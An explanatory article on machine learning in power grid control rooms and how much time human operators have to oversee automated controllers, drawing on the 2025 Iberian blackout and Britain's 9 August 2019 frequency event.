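# Closed-loop machine learning on power grids and the problem of human oversight

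## How a power grid is controlled, and what closing the loop means

A power grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers and switches that supplies electricity to homes and businesses. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to customers. The grid needs constant adjustment. Simple automatic devices have made some of the adjustments for more than a century, and people in control rooms have made most of the others.

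Machine learning is software that fits its rules to data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Control rooms first used it to make forecasts, sort alarms and recommend actions. The operator, the person on shift who is responsible for the grid, could take this advice or ignore it. Some newer systems send commands to equipment themselves. In this arrangement, called a closed loop, measurements lead to commands, the commands change the state of the grid, and new measurements lead to further commands, without a person approving each one.

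### Frequency, voltage and line limits

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to deliver power at the moment customers use it. Nearly all grids run on alternating current, which completes 50 or 60 cycles a second depending on the country. This frequency, measured in hertz, follows the speed of the large generators, which all spin in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's four big grids, and its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) likens each one to a single large machine. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the generators' spinning rotors, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of power speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency.

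A grid's inertia is the energy stored in the spinning rotors of its generators. The more inertia a grid has, the more slowly its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, which leaves more time to respond. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters, which are power electronics with no spinning mass, so they can only imitate this effect.

Small mismatches happen all the time and do no harm. A large one can disrupt equipment and cause power plants to disconnect to avoid damage. NERC (2019) warned in a petition on its frequency standard that this could lead to widespread blackouts.

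Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire, differs from one street to the next. Appliances tolerate some deviation from the nominal voltage, usually up to 5 percent either way at the customer's meter in North America. Too little voltage stalls motors, and too much wears out or destroys equipment.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power. Motors, transformers and the lines themselves draw energy to build up magnetic fields and return it a moment later, twice in every cycle. This back-and-forth flow is reactive power, and engineers measure it in volt-amperes reactive (VAR). It does no net work, but the current that carries it heats the wires and lowers the voltage. A capacitor supplies reactive power and raises the voltage nearby. When a line with resistance R and reactance X (the opposition its magnetic field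 offers to alternating current) delivers real power P and reactive power Q at voltage V, the voltage drop along the line is roughly (RP + XQ)/V. If rooftop solar panels push power back up the line, P turns negative, and voltage can rise towards the far end.

The current a line can carry is also limited, because current heats the conductor and a hot line sags towards trees and the ground. Operators cannot send power down a chosen line, because it divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. To relieve one line, they have to change where power enters or leaves the grid, or open and close switches to change the paths. A line or transformer is congested when it carries more than its limit, or would do so after a fault. Operators have to plan for possible faults because the N-1 rule requires a grid to survive the loss of any single element. A line running at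 half its limit can therefore have no spare capacity, if losing another element would push it to its limit.

### From sensor to command

*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of a control room into forecasting load, scheduling generation to meet it, and working out which lines the power will flow through. Operators in North America have to pass a NERC exam and then train on their own network. They also have to comply with the NERC standards, which run to 1,926 pages by the paper's count, as well as regional and company rules.

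Much of an operator's job under pressure is recognizing situations that resemble past ones. Kroposki's slide deck *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, borrows a model of fast decisions from the psychologist Gary Klein. In this model, an experienced operator sees the alarms, recalls a similar case, checks the remedy in a study or simulation if there is time, and then changes generator output or issues instructions.

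A chain of devices and software connects the equipment to that decision. Sensors in substations scale thousands of volts and amperes down to signals that a small computer can read. A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects the readings, typically polling each point every two to six seconds, according to NERC. The readings arrive at slightly different times, and some are wrong or missing.

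State estimation software cleans up the meter readings using a model of the network. For any assumed set of voltages x, it can calculate what each meter should show, h(x). It then searches for the x that minimises the sum of (z − h(x))²/σ² over all meters, where z is the actual reading and σ is the meter's usual error, so more accurate meters count for more. The software can discard a reading that fits badly with its neighbours. This works well on transmission grids, which have more meters than the calculation needs, but many distribution grids have too few.

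An energy management system (EMS) uses the estimate to test what would happen if a given line or generator failed. The operator decides what to do and sends the command through SCADA to a motor or a breaker, or by telephone to a power plant. Within seconds, the next readings show whether it worked.

### Loops that closed long ago

Several kinds of grid equipment have always acted without an operator. A protection relay compares the current or voltage at one place with a fixed setting and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a short circuit. Under-frequency relays cut off blocks of customers when frequency falls to a set value, as a last resort to keep the grid from collapsing.

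A governor on a generator works much like cruise control in a car. NERC gives 5 percent as a typical setting, known as droop. At that setting, the governor responds to a frequency error of 5 percent, or 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, by calling for the generator's full output. The response is proportional, so a dip of 0.3 hertz draws about a tenth of capacity, or 50 megawatts from a 500-megawatt unit with that much to spare. Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz.

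Automatic generation control does that over the following minutes. Each company responsible for balancing an area computes its area control error (ACE) at least every six seconds. Leaving out a small correction for meter error, the formula is

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, is the area's share of the duty to support frequency. In NERC's worked example an area with a B of −50 is buying 300 megawatts, but 310 are flowing in, and frequency stands at 60.01 hertz. The first bracket gives −10. The second term adds 5, because frequency is a little high and the area ought to be pushing it down. The error is −5 megawatts, so the area should generate 5 more. The software sends raise or lower signals to power plants on this basis all day, and nobody approves them one by one.

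Each of these rules is short and uses only a few measurements. An engineer wrote it, and another engineer can work out on paper what it will do. People still made the decisions that had many possible answers, such as which of forty capacitors to switch, which wind farm to turn down, or which breaker to open to shift power off a heavily loaded line.

Software now makes some of those decisions too. Some controllers use optimisation. Model predictive control, for example, uses an explicit model of the grid to find the best sequence of actions over a short future period, carries out only the first, and then solves the problem again with fresh measurements. An engineer can read its objective and constraints. A learned controller is harder to inspect because its rule for choosing actions comes from fitting a large set of numbers to data or simulation. This is often done by reinforcement learning,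 in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Either kind of controller can be limited to giving advice or given direct command of a switch, so the way software chooses an action does not determine who approves it.

### One capacitor, four arrangements

Suppose a distribution line serves a few hundred homes on a sunny Sunday in spring. A capacitor bank came on during the previous evening's peak demand to keep the voltage up, and it is still on. By noon, rooftop solar panels are sending power back up the line, and a meter near the far end reads 128 volts, above the upper limit of 126. Switching the capacitors off would lower the reading to about 125.

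Suppose the software only advises. It displays a recommendation to switch off the bank, perhaps with a forecast of the resulting voltage. The operator checks the recommendation, finds the bank on the network diagram and sends the command. If the operator is busy, the bank stays on and the voltage stays high.

The company could instead let the software act after approval. The program prepares the command and sends it once the operator clicks "yes". This saves a minute of work and removes the chance of selecting the wrong switch, but it also makes it very easy to agree. Here too, the capacitors stay on if the operator doesn't answer.

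Under a veto arrangement, the screen shows that the bank will switch off in sixty seconds, and the bank does so unless the operator cancels. Finally, the software may act alone. It opens the switch once the reading has stayed above the limit for a set time, and the operator finds the event in the log.

The operator is in the loop when the software only gives advice or needs prior approval, since nothing happens until a person agrees. The operator is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can veto or correct its actions in time. People are out of the loop when the software acts before anyone could intervene, so they set the limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. Only the on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop arrangements are closed loops.

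An operator is on the loop only if they can intervene in time. A sixty-second veto window gives an operator real control on a quiet Sunday, but in a storm it may run out before anyone has read the message. That operator is then out of the loop, even if the arrangement is officially called on the loop. Operators also cannot always undo an action right after it happens. A capacitor bank that has been switched off, for example, has to discharge, commonly for about five minutes, before it can safely be switched back on. The time available to people varies enormously between grid tasks, and engineers and regulators disagree about which arrangement suits which task.

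### What machine learning does in control rooms now

Most machine learning on power grids still only gives advice, and much of that advice is forecasting. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load, gives an unusually specific account in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). ERCOT was using two learned tools. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can change their use quickly. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. They average the results of several models and use a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Another tool, for finding the errors behind odd market prices, was still in development. The rule-based method it is meant to replace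 could leave some errors undetected for more than six months.

The same paper lists language models that would help operators in real time only as a potential use. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do. Other companies are moving in the same direction on forecasting. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade news, includes a partnership between the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper and Google.

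Alarms are the other obvious target. Kroposki describes 1,000 an hour, far more than anyone can read, and many of them are symptoms of a single fault. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body with utilities as members, has built a language-model tool called aLLarMa to sort them. In the demonstration in EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), an operator types a request in plain English, such as one for all voltage alarms, and gets a table, a diagram and an explanation. The 2026 version adds basic suggested actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says this design eliminates made-up answers. That is a strong claim for a tool that EPRI itself calls early-stage in its slides and that was shown on a single substation.

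eGridGPT, from the same Colorado laboratory as Kroposki's slides, is more ambitious. As Choi and colleagues describe it, a language model reads the operating procedures and suggests actions, a physics-based simulation of the grid tries them out, and the operator gets a recommendation. The operator makes the final decision, for two reasons that the designers state plainly: the software has no legal accountability, and it has no means of carrying out its own suggestions. Their first test was modest. The model matched equipment names between the real-time and the planning versions of a grid model, a tedious clerical job. A simulation of one grid event with the converted model then came out close to a simulation of the same event based on the energy management system's state estimate. That is useful, but it says little about the quality of advice in an emergency.

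A later addition, an alarm tool called SEA-IT, carries out its recommendations after approval. In Kroposki's illustration, several substations have stopped reporting, lines are overloading and frequency is falling. The tool proposes restarting the communication link, then recalculating the power flows, then redispatching generation, and waits for a yes or no each time. Choi (2026) reports in *Control Room of the Future* that the laboratory was running the tool on its own computers by June 2026. Choi lists three practical obstacles to wider use: confidentiality agreements block access to training data, security rules keep control rooms from using the cloud, and the models have never been trained on the rare extreme events in which operators most need help.

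Koster's Delft thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), reports that European transmission companies have also made their first deployments of AI decision-support tools, at a time when congestion is more frequent and operators have to piece together information from several separate systems. In the United States, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are testing operator-support tools in the laboratory's operations centre, with the stated aim of augmenting human oversight, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

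Nobody seems to have systematically counted how power grids use AI, so the claim that most of this use is advisory rests on accounts like these and on the trade press. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit have held back its use elsewhere. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. Verdantix's *Market Insight* likewise describes quick adoption in forecasting and planning but little in real-time autonomous control. There is also no shared scale for autonomy yet. EPRI has started a project to write one, with more than 25 founding members including NERC, and T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists autonomy levels among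 the topics the project's framework will cover.

RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes grid companies that already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, on a grid that runs much faster than human operators can respond. But relays and automatic switches were isolating faults at that speed long before machine learning, so the description alone does not show that a learned controller controls any part of the grid.

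## How long a human has to act

Suppose a fault is pushing voltage up, or a controller has just sent a bad command. An operator can prevent the damage only if four steps fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to execute < time until harm

The control room receives new readings only every few seconds, and an important alarm may arrive among a hundred others. Understanding the alarm can take much longer than noticing it, because the same alarm often has several possible causes. Carrying out a response takes more time, because equipment has to move and the operator sometimes has to telephone a power plant. An operator who supervises a software controller also has to work out whether it caused the change on the screen or is responding to it.

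The time until harm depends partly on how the grid company runs the grid, since a grid well inside its limits takes longer to reach them. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, observes that enough operating margin gives operators time to detect, identify and correct a problem. Margin costs money, for instance when the grid company has to run power plants that the market would have left idle.

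### From milliseconds to hours

The table below ranks some grid processes by speed. The figures on reserves (power that generators, batteries or customers hold ready to correct an imbalance) come from ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, and from AEE (2025), the Spanish wind power association. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 2025 collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids, supplies the figures on relays and power swings.

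| Process | Time | What acts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-resolution sensor takes a reading | every 20 milliseconds | instrument | EPRI |
| An overvoltage relay disconnects a power plant | instantly, or after a set delay | relay | Power Magazine |
| Power swings back and forth once between parts of a grid | 1.6 to 5 seconds | generator controls damp it | Power Magazine |
| The first frequency reserves respond | within seconds | automatic control | ACER |
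| Secondary reserves correct the remaining imbalance | seconds to minutes | automatic signal from the grid company | AEE |
| A transformer takes its first step to correct voltage | after 10 to 60 seconds | automatic control at many sites | EPRI |
| Software rechecks what would happen after a fault | every 5 to 15 minutes | software, which informs the operator | EPRI |
| Tertiary reserves come in | within 15 minutes | a person's instruction | AEE |
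| Planners recheck the day's voltage plan | about 4 hours ahead, or less | people with simulation software | EPRI |

Tertiary reserve is the fastest process in the table that a person has to start. Its power must arrive within fifteen minutes, which includes the time a plant needs to change its output. Operators can give an instruction much faster than that.

It is hard to say how much faster, because measurements of reaction times in working control rooms are scarce. The best available evidence is a record of how often operators acted. On the morning of 28 April 2025, before the blackout, Spain's transmission operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to EPRI. In one ten-minute stretch they disconnected 17 shunt reactors (coils that lower the voltage), put 5 lines back into service and changed 2 voltage settings on a direct-current link.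 These 24 actions averaged one every 25 seconds for the control room as a whole.

EPRI doubts that anyone can understand the grid at that pace. Software that checks for dangerous faults runs every five to fifteen minutes, so its last result is out of date after a burst of switching. Local transformers and customers' equipment also take time to settle after each change, so operators commonly wait between actions to see what each one has done. In an emergency they may have to skip the wait, and the grid can then enter a risky state without their knowledge. The 25 seconds are a fair estimate of how fast people can issue commands, but checking the results takes longer.

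### When there are too many decisions

A person may have plenty of time to check any one of a controller's actions and still be unable to supervise the controller, because it takes too many of them. For example, a controller that set the voltage on 200 feeders, the distribution lines that carry power out from a substation, might make one decision per feeder every 5 minutes. That would be 2,400 decisions an hour, which would give a single reviewer 1.5 seconds for each.

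A reviewer with five minutes to check 200 feeders has 1.5 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one person can cover 10 feeders, and the company would need 20 reviewers on every shift. Adding reviewers costs money but can give each feeder enough time for a proper check. It doesn't help with a two-second event, which is too fast for any of them to stop.

A cheaper solution is to show the reviewer only the decisions that change something. If the controller leaves the equipment alone in 98 percent of its decisions, 48 decisions an hour remain, and the reviewer has 75 seconds for each. But the reviewer then never sees when the controller should have acted and did not. Checking one feeder at a time can also hide a shared error. For example, a faulty solar forecast could make the controller switch off forty capacitors, each for a reason that looks sensible for its own feeder. The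 review also requires steady attention, which people tend to lose after watching automation for hours.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Power Magazine, the blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours. It was the worst on the European grid in over 20 years and, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the first caused by a cascade of disconnections at rising voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators, which published its final report on 20 March 2026.

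The voltage had been varying noticeably since about 10:30. At one point that morning, according to EPRI, it moved by roughly 45 kilovolts in five minutes on a 400-kilovolt grid, which triggered protection equipment that disconnected some large customers. Soon after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the Iberian Peninsula. A second, slower swing followed at 12:19 between the peninsula and the rest of the continent. Operators in Spain and France cut exports and put idle lines back into service. These measures calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power much as a capacitor does.

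By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts. Over the next 48 seconds the output of Spain's large renewable plants fell by about 500 megawatts. Most of these plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the real power they produced, whatever the voltage. EPRI gives the permitted range of power factors as 0.98 to 1. At 0.98 a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of real power, so a fall of 500 megawatts removes up to about 100 megavolt-amperes of absorption. The grid needed more absorption at that point, and the voltage rose further.

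ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press briefing, gives the rest of the sequence. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and a further 928 megawatts across five provinces from 12:33:17. Each loss reduced the grid's absorption of reactive power, so the voltage rose and triggered the next disconnections. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal lost synchronism, meaning their generators no longer turned in step with those in the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were out.

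The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the Granada trip. In that time, even at its fastest pace that morning, the control room would on average have completed less than one switching action. Spain's control centre for renewable plants receives readings from each of the larger plants every 12 seconds, so it would have had one or two new readings from each. The voltage began to rise at 12:32:00, 79 seconds before the loss of synchronism, which was enough time for about three actions. But there was little to notice at that point, because the voltage was still within Spain's limit and pv magazine reports that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

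The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal developed faster than the European rules for classifying grid incidents allow for. The rules count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain it stayed more than 10 percent above nominal for just 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report that gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces.

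### Why operators switched the reactors by hand

A shunt reactor lowers the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which is the opposite of what the capacitor bank on a distribution line does. It can only be on or off. Spain used its reactors for slow adjustments, such as between day and night, and relied on large conventional generators to respond to fast changes. A reactor that switches a few times a day does not obviously need an automatic controller. Frequent switching also wears out the equipment, and a badly designed automatic scheme can switch the reactor back and forth or overcorrect the voltage.

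On 28 April this division of labour broke down. Few large generators were running, and operators used the reactors to make up for the shortage. They took reactors out of service when the voltage dipped during the swings, then had to put them back when it rose again. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E. Operators could not connect the rest in time because each manual switching took time to process.

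Other countries automate more of this. EPRI reports that the French transmission company RTE has automatic switching on about half of its reactors and capacitors. In Sweden in 2022, a grid fault lasted seven seconds, which is very long for a short circuit, and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but EPRI credits the scheme with helping to prevent a collapse. These are local controllers that compare a voltage with a limit and use no machine learning.

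According to Power Magazine, the panel tells grid companies to introduce automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker recommendation, that companies should analyse the options in detail and Europe should consider a common approach where appropriate. Either way, the recommendation is voluntary. One expert whose reaction Science Media Centre España collected says the time needed for manual operation is incompatible with events this fast.

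### What the blackout proves about human control

The process was clearly too fast for people in the last 22 seconds, but it is much less clear that their slowness caused the blackout.

The panel names manual switching as one of many causes. Several conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. This left almost no margin between normal operation and mass disconnection. Rooftop solar systems, which neither the transmission nor the distribution companies could see, also disconnected as the voltage rose.

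Automatic equipment caused some of the damage. At a number of plants the overvoltage protection was set too low, or had no delay to let a brief spike pass, so it disconnected generators that should have stayed on. EPRI suggests this could happen while the main grid was still within limits because of the transformers that connect many solar and wind plants to it. These transformers step 400 kilovolts down to 220 and adjust their ratio to hold the lower voltage steady, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before they start adjusting. In places the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side was rising by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds, so the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side could become too high before the transformer reacted.

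Automatic load shedding acted within the time available, but it did not help either. Between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, under-frequency relays disconnected customers in both countries, as designed. But the original problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines. EPRI thinks the load shedding may have made matters worse.

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have stopped the cascade, according to Power Magazine, whereas more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. Because 42 percent of reactor capacity was idle, quick automatic switching might plausibly have prevented the blackout. This is an inference, since the reactors would have had to be in the right places and come on early enough. A controller that reacted to every dip during the swings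 might also have switched some of them off, as the operators did.

The case therefore supports automating a simple response to high voltage. It provides little evidence about learned controllers, since none appears among the causes and the proposed remedy does not require one.

People also had far more than 22 seconds to deal with the underlying weakness. The night before, one of the two generators chosen to control voltage in the southwest was reported unavailable for the next day, and Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, did not schedule a replacement. That day Spain had fewer large generators controlling voltage than on any other day of 2025. In recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI, transmission operators discuss the shortage of such generators in the south and mention the merit order, the market's ranking of power plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more.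 The recordings do not show whether the operators thought they were allowed to override that ranking. EPRI also asks why nobody brought back hydroelectric plants, which start quickly and had been running earlier that morning.

EPRI's sponsors own power plants, so they benefit if attention falls on the grid company. The review also came out before the panel's final report and explicitly makes no finding of blame. Still, its account of the morning is relevant to the time condition. Human control requires enough time to act, but operators must also recognise the danger and have the authority to spend money on avoiding it.

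Red Eléctrica (2026) rejected the criticism on the day the final report was published, under the headline that it "did not fail". The company points out that the N-1 rule covers a single loss, whereas at least nine incorrect generator disconnections happened together, while transmission voltages were within limits. It adds that conventional plants absorbed too little reactive power, and that panel members from outside the company ran simulations in which the blackout did not happen once those plants absorbed more. It also notes that the panel did not list the company's scheduling of generation among the causes.

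This is a serious defence regarding the generators' part in the failure, but the company's statement does not address manual switching. The panel's report also cannot clear Red Eléctrica of responsibility, because the panel expressly left liability to the national authorities.

In June 2026, Marina Serrano, president of the power companies' association Aelec, still blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid with so little conventional generation, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). In October, the Spanish regulator CNMC reprimanded Red Eléctrica for coordination failures, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026).

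In its first report on the blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called for a voltage control service that included all types of generation. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 the company had cleared 15 gigawatts of renewables to help control voltage, about 46 percent of the capacity that could do so. Plants that respond to voltage automatically relieve the operator of part of the task.

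### Data centres that disconnect within seconds

Large customers can also leave operators too little time to act. A data centre may draw as much power as a city, and its protection systems can switch it to backup power within seconds of detecting a voltage dip. The grid then suddenly has too much generation, and frequency and voltage rise. NERC has analysed many disconnections of computing loads since 2022, in Texas and on the large grid that serves eastern North America. The companies' planning studies had not predicted them.

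NERC responded with a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind, scheduled for 4 May 2026. It had issued only two before. The draft in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres, and sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies.

Most of the seven actions have to happen well before a disturbance or after it. Planners should obtain each facility's protection settings, including the voltage at which it disconnects and how long it takes to reconnect, and build them into their models. At least once a year, they should study how much computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and they should repeat the study when a facility grows or changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Before a facility enters service, the grid company should test it at full load and at no load, if possible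 with a voltage change of at least 10 percent. Planners should also correct weaknesses on the grid's side so that ordinary faults do not disconnect these facilities, and fault recorders should capture what each facility does during a disturbance.

The only action that directly concerns the control room is that operators should have a way to communicate with computing sites and instruct them, by voice or through SCADA, to prevent emergencies. This can work when spare capacity on the grid runs low over an afternoon and a data centre has time to reduce its demand. An operator's instruction cannot stop a protection system that has already detected a voltage dip, so the system's settings have to be right beforehand.

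The alert does not require grid companies to take any of these steps, and NERC cannot penalise them for declining. They only had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer its questions by 3 August. Data centre owners did not have to reply, because NERC's registration rules did not yet cover them.

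## Fast frequency response

When a large power plant trips, frequency starts to fall, and it can fall too far before the control room receives new readings. Batteries, generators and relays therefore have to respond automatically. Fast frequency response is the quickest of these responses, injecting or withdrawing power within about a second or two. Today it follows fixed rules that an engineer can draw on a sheet of paper. Researchers have proposed replacing some of these rules with neural networks.

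### How fast frequency falls

Engineers express a grid's inertia in seconds, as the inertia constant H. H is the energy in the spinning rotors at normal speed divided by the generators' combined rated power S. At H = 4 seconds, the rotors hold as much energy as the generators produce in 4 seconds at full power.

The energy of a rotor grows with the square of its speed. At frequency f the rotors hold HS(f/f0)², where f0 is the normal frequency. If the grid suddenly loses an amount of generation ΔP, the rotors make up the difference and lose that much energy every second. Close to f0, each hertz corresponds to 2HS/f0 of energy, so the initial rate of change is

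df/dt = −f0 × (ΔP/S) / 2H

Suppose a 50-hertz grid loses 5 percent of its power. With an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, frequency falls at 50 × 0.05 / 8, or 0.31 hertz per second. With an H of 2 seconds, it falls at 0.63 hertz per second. If nothing responds, frequency drops 1 hertz in about 3.2 seconds in the first case and 1.6 seconds in the second.

The calculation leaves out the fall in demand as frequency drops. Many motors slow down with frequency and draw less power, an effect that *Comparative Analysis on Inertia Estimation Algorithms (IEAs) in Providing Proper Frequency Response* (2026) represents with a damping constant D. If demand falls by 1 percent for every 1 percent fall in frequency (D = 1), the 3.2 seconds increase to about 4.1 and the 1.6 seconds to about 2. Other omissions make the result too optimistic. Losing the plant also disconnects its rotor, which lowers H, and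 the disturbance may trip more plants. The formula also uses one average frequency for the whole grid, although frequency falls faster near the lost plant at first.

### From measurement to load shedding

A battery that provides fast frequency response measures frequency at its own grid connection and does not wait for an external signal. Measuring frequency quickly is difficult because one cycle takes 20 milliseconds at 50 hertz and a fault distorts the wave, so a device that decides too quickly may react to noise. The rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) is even harder to measure. In *Theoretical and Experimental Limitations of RoCoF Estimation*, Gutiérrez-Florensa, Sanniti and colleagues (2025) point out that estimates become less precise on grids with low inertia and many inverters, which also have the least time to respond.

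The controller does nothing while frequency stays inside a narrow deadband around 50 hertz. Outside it, most controllers apply droop, the proportional rule that governors on generators also use:

change in power = −rated power × (f − f0) / (R × f0)

R is the droop setting, typically 5 percent for a governor. A battery has no valves or turbine to move, so it can respond much more steeply than a governor.

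Britain's service for sudden losses, Dynamic Containment, uses a droop line with a bend in it. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, sets out the line in its *Dynamic Response Services Provider Guidance* (2026). The deadband extends 0.015 hertz either side of 50 hertz. Beyond it, power rises gently to 5 percent of the contracted amount at an error of 0.2 hertz, then steeply to 100 percent at 0.5 hertz. A 50-megawatt battery would deliver 2.5 megawatts at 49.8 hertz, about 26 at 49.65 and all 50 at 49.5.

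As frequency recovers, the battery reduces its output along the same line, so slower reserves have to bring frequency the rest of the way back to its target before the battery runs out of energy.

If frequency keeps falling, under-frequency relays disconnect customers. Britain's scheme has nine stages, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, and the first acts at 48.8 hertz. In the example above, with no response, frequency would reach that level in under four seconds at H = 4 and under two at H = 2.

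### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Relays triggered that first stage on a Friday afternoon in 2019. ESO, which then ran the British grid and is now NESO, was holding 1,022 megawatts of fast response, enough for the largest single loss it had to plan for. About 770 megawatts of this varied with frequency, and the rest switched on at a set frequency. ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) gives the timeline.

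| Time | Event | Generation lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Lightning strikes a line north of London, and protection clears the fault in under 0.1 seconds. Small generators disconnect (about 150 MW) and the Hornsea wind farm drops 737 MW | 887 MW |
| 16:52:34 | A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant trips, and more small generators disconnect. The fast response begins | 1,481 MW |
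| 16:52:44 | The response reaches at least 650 MW | |
| 16:52:58 | Frequency stops falling at 49.1 Hz | |
| 16:53:18 | Frequency recovers to 49.2 Hz | |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips | 1,691 MW |
| 16:53:49 | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnect 931 MW of demand | |
| 16:53:58 | The second gas turbine at Little Barford trips | 1,878 MW |
| 16:54:20 | The control room starts instructing generators to restore frequency | |
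| 16:57:15 | Frequency is back at 50 Hz | |

About 1.1 million customers lost power, for between 15 and 45 minutes.

The 1,481 megawatts lost in the first second or so were about 5 percent of demand, the same share as in the worked example. Frequency fell more slowly than in the example, taking 25 seconds to drop by 0.9 hertz, mostly because of the automatic response. That response stopped the fall even though the loss was almost 50 percent larger than ESO had planned for, but all of it was already in use when the gas turbine tripped.

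People played no part in stopping the first fall in frequency. From about 16:53, before the relays acted, the control room was calling up 400 megawatts of reserve plant. Its actions totalled 1,240 megawatts by the time frequency returned to 50 hertz. The load shedding also worked, although it disconnected only 3.2 percent of demand instead of the intended 5 percent.

Much of the damage came from automatic equipment with poor settings. About 350 megawatts of small generators disconnected because their relays detected frequency changing faster than 0.125 hertz per second. These relays are meant to detect when part of the grid has been cut off from the rest. But by the formula above, a grid with H = 4 reaches that rate after losing just 2 percent of its power. The relays responded to a shortage of generation as if it were a local disconnection, which deepened the shortage.

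Hornsea's turbine controllers reacted wrongly to the brief dip in voltage and shut the turbines down. The controllers were running on the manufacturer's standard settings while a transformer and a circuit were out of service and the wind farm's own network was weak. The wind farm's owner, Orsted, has since changed the software.

*An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver et al., 2021) rebuilt the event in an independent simulation that closely matched the recorded frequency. In some of its alternative scenarios, nobody lost power, either because the grid had better frequency response or because more small generators followed the latest guidance on relay settings. Either improvement would have had to be in place well before the lightning struck.

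### What current services require

Dynamic Containment began in October 2020. Two other British services handle the smaller frequency deviations that occur in normal operation, and NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* gives the required speeds for all three. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) buys response in the four speed classes defined in its *Market ancillary service specification* (2024). The fastest started on 9 October 2023, according to AEMO's *Amendment of the MASS Very Fast FCAS*.

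| Service | Required speed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Containment (Britain) | starts within 0.5 s, full power within 1 s | contain a sudden loss |
| Dynamic Moderation (Britain) | starts within 0.5 s, full power within 1 s | help when frequency nears its operating limits |
| Dynamic Regulation (Britain) | starts within 2 s, full power within 10 s | correct ordinary small deviations |
| Very fast (Australia) | first second | stop the change in frequency |
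| Fast (Australia) | first 6 seconds | stop the change in frequency |
| Slow (Australia) | first 60 seconds | stabilise frequency |
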